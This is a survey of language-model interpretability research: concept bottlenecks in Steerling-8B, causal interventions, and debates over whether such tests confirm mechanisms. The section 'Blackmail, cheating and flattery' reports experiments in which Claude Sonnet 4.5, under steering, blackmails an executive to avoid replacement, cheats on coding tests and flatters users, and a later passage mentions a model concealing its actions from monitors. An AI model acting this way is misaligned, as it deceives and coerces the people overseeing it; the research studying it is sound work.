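| Residual | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.30 |
| Total | (2.0, 1.5) | 2.75 |

Setting the score for "Mediterranean cuisine" to zero, with the other two parts held fixed, lowers the logit of "olive" by exactly 2. Its odds against a token that the concept doesn't affect then fall by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Madsen and colleagues explain a whole passage by adding up each concept's contributions to its tokens and ranking the concepts by their totals, a method they call concept attribution.

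The contributions add up to the logit by definition, because the residual makes up any difference. The sum would be just as exact if the concept vectors were random. The explanation is useful only if the residual has little effect and the scores match their descriptions, and both depend on training.

### How Steerling-8B learned its concepts

Training a bottleneck requires concept labels. Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million short passages, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained a smaller model to label about 11 billion passages.

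They then checked whether the concept names made sense to people. Annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept. Across 100 concepts, they rated the words as forming a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and as incoherent in 17%. In blind ratings for 34 concepts, the machine-written names scored 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the words, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 or less for names of similar concepts. These results support the names, but the study didn't test whether the model's variables match them.

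Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It learns to fill in hidden tokens, and it writes in blocks of 64 tokens instead of strictly from left to right. Its training combines the usual loss for predicting text with three others. The first compares the concept scores with the labels. Because a label applies to a whole passage, the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once:

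p(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.93. The second loss trains the unnamed concepts to rebuild what the named ones leave out, and the third penalises linear correlation between the two groups. Training also drops the residual at random, so the model can't rely on it too heavily.

### What the concepts cost in performance

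Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, average between 48.2% and 67.3%. The gap is wider after training to follow instructions, when Steerling-8B averages 33.6% on six benchmarks and the three best of five comparison models score between 51.7% and 55.4%.

These comparisons can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effects of less computation and different data. To isolate the effect of the concepts, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept module, including ordinary next-token predictors. They concluded that the module's effect on performance is small and stays fixed as models scale. But Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these runs, and they didn't train an 8-billion-parameter model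 without the module. Trends from the smaller models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, close to the actual 2.72. This supports their forecast for models with concepts, but doesn't measure how much the concepts affect performance at that size.

A smaller model trained with a strict bottleneck, meaning no residual, levelled off at about 31% accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, instead of 36%. The researchers therefore kept the residual.

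### Testing the explanations

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each prediction comes from the concepts by adding up the absolute contributions of the named part, the unnamed part and the residual, then calculating the share from the first two. In the "olive" example, this share is 2.45 / 2.75 = 89%. Steerling-8B scored 88% before instruction training and 89% after.

This figure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so the share that a person can read may be much lower. Concepts can also account for most of each logit without determining which token the model prefers. Suppose the concepts contribute 9 to both "olive" and "butter", while the residual contributes 1 to "olive" and 0 to "butter". The concepts would account for at least 90% of each logit, but the model's preference for "olive" would come entirely from the residual.

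A more direct test is to remove the residual from the finished model. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks, which is good evidence that the two groups of concepts together carry most of what those tasks need.

Madsen and colleagues also asked a language model to rate how well each named concept's description matches the tokens the concept promotes most. The average rating was 3.73 out of 5 at the end of the main training run, even though no loss directly trained for this match.

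Steering was less successful at first. They added a concept's vector to the activations before the module and had a language model give the resulting text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for its quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either rating is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
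| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the main training run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered toward them. The model used the concepts' vectors to produce its output, but its training had never added them to its earlier activations. The further training, which included teaching the model to respond to such additions, made steering about as effective as prompting had been on the earlier version.

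### Information that the names leave out

The main objection to concept bottlenecks is leakage. A score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, or information can reach the output without passing through the named scores.

Concept scores can leak extra information because they are continuous. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which a model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts. Suppose one of the concepts is "this is a 3". A yes-or-no answer would carry little information about the other digits. But an 8 looks more like a 3 than a 1 does, so the next layer could use a score of 0.10 instead of 0.01 as evidence that the digit is probably an 8, and therefore even.

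*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example where the concept's name is more misleading. A model predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the encoded team name helps the model predict correctly.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) tested three ways to keep extra information out of concept scores: training the scores before the task, adding unnamed concepts to absorb the extra information, and removing correlations between concepts. The scores still held much more information than the concepts themselves. Steerling-8B relies partly on methods similar to the last two.

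*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes measuring how much more a concept's predicted value reveals about the answer than its true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied this measure to four designs for image models. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the answer from the image, so a low score doesn't rule out the other kind of leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) explains that designers allow such bypasses because forcing a model to use only its concept scores can make it much less accurate.

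Madsen and colleagues respond by separating the causal claim from the description. If the variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender, its calculated contribution is still correct, but its description is incomplete. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't help someone who turns down "sports" and unknowingly changes how the model writes about women.

They also tried to prevent leakage during training. At first, the module always used the true concept labels instead of the model's scores, so the model could not pass extra information through those scores. The share of true labels later fell to half, and then to zero in the final stages. In a smaller model, reducing the share to zero early left benchmark performance unchanged, but the match between concepts and their descriptions stalled near 2.6 instead of reaching about 3.7. Steerling-8B kept a match of 3.77 after switching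 to its own scores.

None of the four interpretability measures reported for Steerling-8B directly tests for leakage, meaning extra information in the concept scores. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for it by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels reveal nothing about the image or the answer, so a model that still predicts well must be getting information some other way. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, while an older one leaked strongly, which suggests that leakage is avoidable, at least in image classifiers. Repeating this test on Steerling-8B would require retraining it.

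### Training a network to match an algorithm

Concept labels specify what a model's scores should be, but not what should happen when someone changes them. Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange intervention training, which trains a network to respond correctly to such changes. Unlike in DAS, the researcher picks a part of the network in advance and trains the network's weights until that part behaves like the variable.

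In the two-names example, a researcher might reserve ten coordinates of a middle layer for the order of the names. After the researcher replaces these coordinates with their values from the sentence about Tom and Ann, the answer should be "Kristi", and the loss is −log p("Kristi"), as in DAS. If the network gives "Kristi" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.6, and at 0.9 it falls to 0.1. The researcher adds this loss to the ordinary loss for answering unmodified sentences.

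This training discourages some leakage. If the ten coordinates also carried the names, the swap might make the network answer "Ann", and the loss would rise. But the training penalises extra information only when it affects the network's answers on the training pairs. It also requires an algorithm for the whole task, which nobody has for predicting ordinary text.

The target can also be another network, as in *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), which explains classifiers that read images together with text, such as memes. It trains an explainer based on GPT-2 to write a sentence about each decision. A copy of the classifier's final part reads the explainer's output and has to match the original's answer, both normally and after the same swap is made in both networks. Adding the swaps and a penalty for differences in weights worked better than plain imitation in most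 cases.

However, the copy receives a summary of the scores that the explainer gave to every word in its vocabulary, rather than the finished sentence. These scores could reveal the classifier's answer even if the sentence gave the wrong reason for it, so leakage is possible here too.

### What a readable model says about ordinary ones

Steerling-8B shows that an 8-billion-parameter language model can produce useful text when most of its output passes through a fixed set of concept vectors. Its training imposed this structure, which assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so the concept directions in its last layer are not evidence that the hypothesis holds for ordinary models.

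Madsen and colleagues point out that models with equal performance can work differently inside, which is one of their reasons for fixing the concepts before training. An explanation of Steerling-8B's answer may therefore be wrong for another model that gives the same answer. If someone attached a concept module to an ordinary model, the contributions would still add up exactly, but the residual might make up most of the total because the model never learned to rely on the concepts.

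Even in Steerling-8B, the module explains only the last step of the computation. Madsen and colleagues write that "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". Suppose the model declines a request and a concept for safety warnings tops the module's list. The list shows that this concept promoted the words of the refusal, but not whether the 32 layers before it responded to a harmful request or to the mention of a demographic group. To find out, a researcher would have to intervene in those layers, as with any other model.

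## What have these methods explained about behaviour?

Researchers have used interventions on ordinary language models to study why a model cheats or makes threats, how it counts through the months, and how it tracks what each character in a story knows. They have also tested whether knowing a model's mechanism helps predict when it will be wrong.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Language models sometimes produce text that sounds enthusiastic or frustrated. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, asked whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotion concepts and whether these representations affect what it does. They had no algorithm to test, so they listed 171 words, from "happy" to "desperate", and looked for a direction for each one:

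1. They had the model write stories on 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, with 12 stories per topic for each emotion. The main character had to feel the emotion, but the story could not name it.
2. They ran the model on each story and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards.
3. They averaged these over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions.
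4. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main directions in which these varied (enough to account for half the variance), and removed those directions from every emotion vector.

Step 3 takes a difference of means, with the other emotions as the comparison group, and step 4 removes directions by projection, as in amnesic probing.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In two messages that differ by one digit, a user feels great after taking 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous 8,000 mg dose. The vectors also seem to track whichever emotion matters for the upcoming text, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a fictional character. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state by training a probe. It did well on held-out dialogues, but the ordinary texts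 that activated it most had little emotional content.

To test whether the vectors affect preferences, the researchers described 64 activities and asked the model to choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then steered the model with a vector while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Under the usual Elo formula, an activity the model had chosen half the time over an alternative would be chosen about 77% of the time after the "blissful" increase and about 15% after the "hostile" decrease.

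Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering with a vector had a correlation of 0.85 with how closely its activity had tracked the model's preferences beforehand. A vector's association with preferences therefore predicted the effect of intervening on it, which is often not true of probes. But the steering was strong, as the added vector was half the average length of an activation.

### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

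Sofroniew and colleagues used much smaller pushes to study misbehaviour. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant at a company. It learns that the company will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than Python can. The test lists happen to be evenly spaced, so the model can pass by checking a few entries and applying a formula that gives wrong sums for other lists. These are the results at a steering strength of 5% of the average activation length:

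| Steering | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the strength of "desperate" went from −10% to +10%. The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the final version showed too many signs of treating the scenario as a test and never blackmailed anyone.

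Steering with either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so neither pleasantness alone nor the disturbance that any steering causes can explain the effect. Steering towards anger increased blackmail at low strengths but reduced it at high ones, when the model instead told the whole company about the affair. A lower blackmail rate therefore doesn't always mean better behaviour.

Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users when it should have disagreed, while steering away from them made it harsh. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence. When steered towards "loving", the model called the ability a "profound gift".

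These experiments show that the vectors can change the behaviour, but not how an active "desperate" vector leads to a threat. Sofroniew and colleagues say that many other representations are probably involved. They call the patterns "functional emotions" and do not claim that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the findings with what emotions do in biological systems to examine whether even "functional" is justified.

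Replications on open models have so far mainly examined the emotion vectors themselves. In Claude, the main direction of variation among the vectors correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. The study did not include steering experiments. Sofroniew and colleagues expected that much simpler models would show the same pattern.

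*Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* repeated the preference experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and found a correlation of −0.962. It presents this as confirming a robust causal structure. Taken at face value, though, the negative sign means that the vectors that accompanied preferred activities made Llama choose those activities less, which contradicts the result for Claude.

### Emotions or situations?

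The vectors get their names from the stories, and a story about a desperate person is usually also about someone with few options left. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that the model may instead be representing the situation: how tight the constraints are, whether anyone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. The "desperate" vector would then change behaviour because it overlaps with a representation of running out of options.

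The design of the stories rules out part of this explanation. The stories for every emotion covered the same 100 topics, so subtracting the overall average removes the effect of the topic. But the circumstances within a topic could still differ between emotions. In the published examples, the "desperate" characters have lost a job, a marriage or the money for their rent, while a "calm" architect reads his old essay over lunch. A vector made from such stories could easily represent both the emotion and the situation.

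Peiris also cites evidence from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more common in that model, while the "paranoia" emotion vector and a "perfectionist" personality vector made them less common. Peiris suggests that the last two have the same effect because both put the model in a careful, risk-aware context.

Two of Peiris's other arguments are weaker. When Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable, activation of the "desperate" vector fell and activation of the "satisfied" vector rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds this odd for an emotion, but a person who believed the proof would be satisfied too. Peiris also writes that steering with "desperate" changed Claude's tone but not its behaviour, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model cheated more and its text showed no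 visible sign of desperation.

Peiris proposes deciding between the two readings by filling gaps in Anthropic's report. Anthropic found active SAE features for concealment in episodes where Mythos Preview hid what it had done, but did not report the emotion vectors for those episodes. If the emotion vectors stayed flat, a monitor based on them would miss this kind of behaviour. For the episodes in which the model failed at a task, Anthropic reported emotion vectors but no SAE features, so Peiris would check whether features for cheating become active before the desperation vector rises.

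The first check would be valuable for monitoring, but neither would settle why "desperate" increases blackmail in Sonnet 4.5, because one signal can precede another without causing it. A more direct test would separate the two explanations by using stories about calm characters with no options and desperate characters with many. Researchers could then steer with a vector for each and compare the effects.

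### How Llama counts through the months

Calendar arithmetic allows a sharper test than emotion vectors, which come without an algorithm that predicts a particular answer, because there are at least two precise ways to do it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The paper found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The model also represents the months in a circle, so it could have started at August and moved six places round, but it doesn't use that method.

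They first used DAS to locate the variables at the last token of the question. Just before the feed-forward block in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months with over 95% IIA. For example, putting "October" from one question into "two months after April" gave "December". Just after that block, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points and IIA for the answer reached about 100%, so the model combines the two inputs in this block.

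Both algorithms predict these results, since both combine a month and a number into a new month. To distinguish them, Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between calendar questions and ordinary sums. Swapping activations from "6+8=" into a question about months should give "February" if the model computes 14 before converting it to a month. The swaps gave the predicted month about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly.

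The researchers also made the opposite swap, putting activations from month questions into ordinary sums. "Five months after April" and "eleven months after October" both lead to September, so they would look the same if the model placed them on a circle of twelve months. If the model adds first, their sums are 9 and 21. After the swap, the model gave different numbers for such questions, as the addition algorithm predicts. It gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never answered with a month. The researchers have no confirmed explanation for the extra 100.

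This experiment also explains some of the model's mistakes. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but swapping the activation from that question into an addition problem can produce 30, the correct sum of 20 + 10. This kind of swap produced the right sum for 63% of the month questions that Llama answered incorrectly. In those cases, the model can add the numbers but fails to turn the sum into a month.

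The model represents the sum as positions on several circles, whose sizes suit decimal numbers instead of the calendar. On a circle of size *T*, the number *n* has this angle:

angle = 360° × n / T

On the circle of size 10, 14 is at 144°, the same angle as 4 and 24, so this circle gives the last digit. The circle of size 2 shows that 14 is even. Feucht and colleagues found circles of size 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 by training probes on ordinary addition. They then used the probes' directions to change the model's sums in calendar questions. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should give "June" instead of "July". These changes usually worked, but only when the researchers made the circles ten times larger than normal, so the model may also represent the sum in other ways.

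Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18 do most of the addition. They fall into groups, one for each size of circle. Zeroing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the block only reduced it to 86%.

How the model turns 14 into February is still unknown. The study also covers only one model, and it tests only questions that count forwards, so Llama might use another method for "four months before July".

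### Who knows what is in the cup?

Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs by telling them a story in which one character misses an important event. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses similar stories to study how Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks what characters believe. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

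Their proposed algorithm labels each character, object and drink as first or second. It then answers in two steps:

1. The labels for Carla and the cup lead to the drink that goes with them, and the algorithm retrieves that drink's label, "second".
2. The label "second" leads to the second drink, and the algorithm retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each step a lookback. The model places one copy of a label next to some information and another where that information will be used later. An attention head matches the two copies and brings the information to the later position.

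To test this, they wrote a second story in which Carla and the cup come first and the drinks are new, so the correct answer is "tea". They took the activation at the last token of the second story's question and put it into the model's run on the original story. If this activation contains the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contains only the label "first", the model should retrieve the first drink in the original story and output "beer".

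Both happened, at different depths. The answer consistently became "beer" between layers 34 and 52, and it became "tea" in all 80 cases after layer 56. "Beer" is not the correct answer to either story, so it is strong evidence for the label, just as "Kristi" was in the two-names example. Swaps at the words for the drinks worked best in layers 33 to 38, which fits the claim that the model stores the labels there first.

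These results show how the model connects characters, objects and drinks, but they are weaker evidence about how it handles belief. The same two steps could answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", a question that involves no one's state of mind. Belief matters more when the story adds that Carla can see what Bob does, because she should then know about the beer. For these stories, the researchers found evidence of a third lookback, which brings information from the sentence about who can see whom into the question.

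Between layers 24 and 31, replacing the activations for either the sentence or the question alone had no effect, but replacing both changed the answer, as expected if the model has to match two copies of a label. But stories with only two characters could not show exactly what information the model retrieves. The experiments also used only questions that the model answered correctly, so they don't explain its mistakes about beliefs.

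### Predicting when a model will be wrong

If a mechanism explains why a model succeeds, checking for it should help predict when the model will fail. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers found causal variables using ordinary prompts, then changed details that should not matter, such as the currency in the price-range task. They then tried to predict which of the model's answers to the changed prompts were correct.

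Their main method is called counterfactual simulation. Suppose the model completes a two-names sentence that has names from another language, and it answers with the first name. The researchers take the value of the position variable from this run and insert it into several sentences that the model has already answered correctly. If the variable really has the value "first", the model should now answer each of them with its own first name. The score is:

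score = (insertions that give the predicted answer) / (all insertions)

A low score suggests that the model reached its answer some other way, so the answer is less likely to be right.

They compared this with a black-box baseline, the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer. They also trained an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt to predict whether the answer would be correct. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones (guessing would give 0.5), using the best of four versions for confidence.

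| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Price range, in another currency | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Facts, with different examples in the prompt | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Facts, in another language | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Exam questions, with distracting text | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
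| Following an instruction, with longer text | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in 8 of the 10 settings tested and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was much less consistent on unchanged prompts. For price ranges, the probe scored 0.955 on unchanged prompts, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. The probe's score fell to 0.627 when the currency changed, so the probe had probably learned signs of success specific to the original prompts.

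Part of the method's advantage comes from a rule that extracts "yes" or "no" from the model's text. With this rule, the method scored 0.856 for the new currency. A version that uses only the probabilities of the first few tokens scored 0.624, no better than confidence. The method also requires a known algorithm and a separate run of the model for every insertion. The gain was small for exam questions on many subjects, where Huang and colleagues knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format.

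A comparison of the same kind of probe trained on different parts of the activations tested whether the causal variables themselves are better predictors. With names from another language, a probe on the causal variable scored 0.806, and one on background information scored 0.541. But on reworded two-names sentences, the background probe did better, at 0.749 against 0.665. Reading a causal variable is therefore not always enough, and much of the improvement seems to come from inserting its value into other prompts and observing the result.

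Features with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this stopped being true as IIA approached 100%. Some features in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it answers correctly, so the mistake must happen later.

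## Can a causal test confirm a mechanism the model lacks?

A causal test can confirm a mechanism that the model lacks. Researchers swap some of a network's activations, observe what the network does, and infer from this what it does without intervention. This inference can fail if the swap opens a path that normally carries no signal, if the alignment map performs computation that researchers attribute to the network, or if the changed activation is unlike any that the network produces by itself.

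### A swap that opens an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values and returns x:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ carries x to the output. The output does not depend on h₁, which Makelov and colleagues call disconnected. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is 0 for every input, so they call it dormant.

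Suppose a researcher swaps along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally, v = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The base input is x = 1, with h = (1, 0, 1), and the source input is x = 5, with h = (5, 0, 5). Measured along v, the base has the value 0.71 and the source 3.54, so the swap adds 2.83v to the base:

h = (1, 0, 1) + 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

output = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

The network now gives the source's answer, just as it would if v carried x to the output. DAS could settle on v as easily as on h₃, because both have an IIA of 100%. But v combines two unrelated values, h₁ and h₂, neither of which affects the output in a normal run. The swap works because h₁ differs between the inputs, and swapping along v turns that difference into a change in h₂, which the output responds to. If the researcher swaps h₁ and h₂ in full, the result is (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1, even though v lies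 entirely within those two values.

The same thing could happen in a language model's feed-forward blocks. A block in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values have no effect on later computation. The residual stream carries information around the block, as h₃ does in the small network.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the order of the names in the two-names task. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the order and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it, while the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes very little. They used DAS to find one direction in that block's hidden values and another in the residual stream just after it. Each swap used two sentences with opposite orders, so a perfect direction would change every answer. In the table, a shift of 100% means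 that, on average, GPT-2 has no preference between the two names after the swap.

| What they swapped | Shift towards the wrong name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
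| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the feed-forward block had an effect that the whole block did not, and removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of that effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, so Makelov and colleagues treat it as a success for DAS. After replacing the feed-forward block's weights with random numbers, they found a direction in the block with an even stronger effect.

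Other researchers had found that changing the weights of one layer can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even if the model doesn't seem to store the fact in that layer. Makelov and colleagues' account may also explain this result. They showed that such an edit has nearly the same effect as intervening along one direction, so the edit could work by activating a dormant path.

### Is the path an illusion?

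Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". The team includes the developers of DAS. They point out that the choice of coordinates in the small network is arbitrary. After a 45° rotation of h₁ and h₂, the same network computes:

output = x − x + x

The first x comes from v, the second from the direction perpendicular to v, and the third from h₃. The swap changes only the first x, so the sum becomes 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In this description, v holds a real copy of x, and another copy normally cancels its effect. Makelov and colleagues accept that the small network allows both descriptions, but they find the second implausible for a language model because almost every feed-forward block between two communicating parts would have to contain a pair of copies that cancel each other.

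Wu and colleagues also criticise the check that removes a direction's disconnected part. When they apply it to h₃, which everyone agrees carries x, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5. But this happens only because the trimmed direction is left shorter than length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, the swap gives 5 again. The same happens with v, because only one direction affects the output of such a small network and trimming turns both h₃ and v into that direction. We therefore can't use this network to judge whether the check is reliable.

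Their objections to the GPT-2 experiments are stronger. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so they see a direction that changes only 4.2% of the answers as a failure to find anything. A 50% shift can leave every answer unchanged, for example if it lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that such shifts matter because several components often contribute to one signal, and three shifts of this size together would change the answer. The experiment on facts has a more serious flaw, since it trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction that only has to turn "Paris" into "Rome" is weak evidence of how a model recalls facts in general.

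Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the name order and found an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the feed-forward block. Both teams therefore agree on where GPT-2 holds this information. Makelov and colleagues have the better case about what GPT-2 does in normal use, because swapping the whole block doesn't help to change the answer. But a researcher who looked at IIA would already have rejected the direction in the block. The small network is more worrying because a researcher couldn't detect the problem from IIA there.

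### When the alignment map does the work

DAS uses an orthogonal matrix as its alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function. Sutter and colleagues proved what happens if there is no further restriction. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them, as one can number all finite texts.
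2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

None of these assumptions is about how the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues consider all five reasonable, though they acknowledge that the second and third can fail in some settings.

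Hierarchical equality, the pair-comparison task from the first DAS experiment, helps explain why the theorem holds. Its natural algorithm computes whether the left pair matches (L) and whether the right pair matches (R), then returns "true" if L and R are equal.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that stores L and the final answer F, then outputs F. Unlike the natural algorithm, it never stores R. But F is true exactly when L and R agree, so a map can recover R by checking whether L equals F. The map's two coordinates are then L and R, as the natural algorithm requires.

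Suppose both pairs match in the base input. The circuit stores L = 1 and F = 1, and the map turns these into L = 1 and R = 1. In the source input, the left pair doesn't match, so the swap changes L to 0 and leaves R at 1. The map then converts these coordinates back into circuit values. Since R = 1 means L and F are equal, it sets F to 0. The circuit outputs "false", as the natural algorithm predicts.

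The map computed the new answer and wrote it into F. After the swap, the circuit copied that answer to the output without comparing anything. Changing L directly, without the map, would have left the output as "true".

The general proof works in a similar way. The activations at any layer identify the input, by the second assumption, so an unrestricted map can compute any variable in the algorithm and store it in a coordinate. After a swap, the map must convert the coordinates back into activations. It can choose activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts, which exist by the third assumption. The spare coordinates keep the information that later steps need. An orthogonal matrix can't do this because it applies the same linear transformation to every activation.

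### High scores on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing flexibility, using reversible neural networks for the non-linear ones. They first trained a three-layer network on the hierarchical equality task, with each object represented as a list of four numbers.

With an orthogonal matrix, the IIA of the natural algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, but with a non-linear map it was close to perfect in all three layers. The choice of map therefore affects whether the separate comparisons still appear to be available in the third layer. The most flexible map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality.

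They also tested an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. Its IIA stayed at about 50% even with the non-linear map. Further experiments suggested that the network does encode the object's identity and that the map was too small to use it. A low score can therefore result from the map's limits rather than the network's.

Sutter and colleagues' second test used the two-names task and four Pythia models. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Non-linear maps reached near-perfect IIA on untrained versions of all four. They also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which can't do the task, but less well than with the untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, these small models' activations become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information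 harder for a map to use.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every stage Sutter and colleagues tested. A model that fails at a task should normally have a low IIA, so a score well above the model's own accuracy suggests that the map has learned the task. They sometimes saw such scores even with orthogonal matrices, so restricting the map to linear functions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

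### What should limit the map?

One reply is that the map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting. It requires knowing how the network responds to every activation, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing in the two-names task, IIA was low. Their maps did work on new sentences that reused the training names, so a test set of such sentences is too easy.

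Geiger, Harding and Icard respond to the theorem by distinguishing implementation from explanation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map is very complicated, because the map still gives a researcher complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that such an implementation may explain very little, since we usually want an explanation to predict behaviour we haven't yet observed.

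They give the example of a child who can do hierarchical equality tasks with shapes and faces. If she succeeds by comparing each pair, she should also do it with arrows once she can tell up from down. If she fails, her internal state didn't represent sameness in general. A map built around the original shapes and faces gives no reason to expect success with arrows. They therefore argue that when an explanation has to generalise, there should be limits on the map and on claims about what a network represents. Their evidence includes the study in which causal variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer changed prompts correctly.

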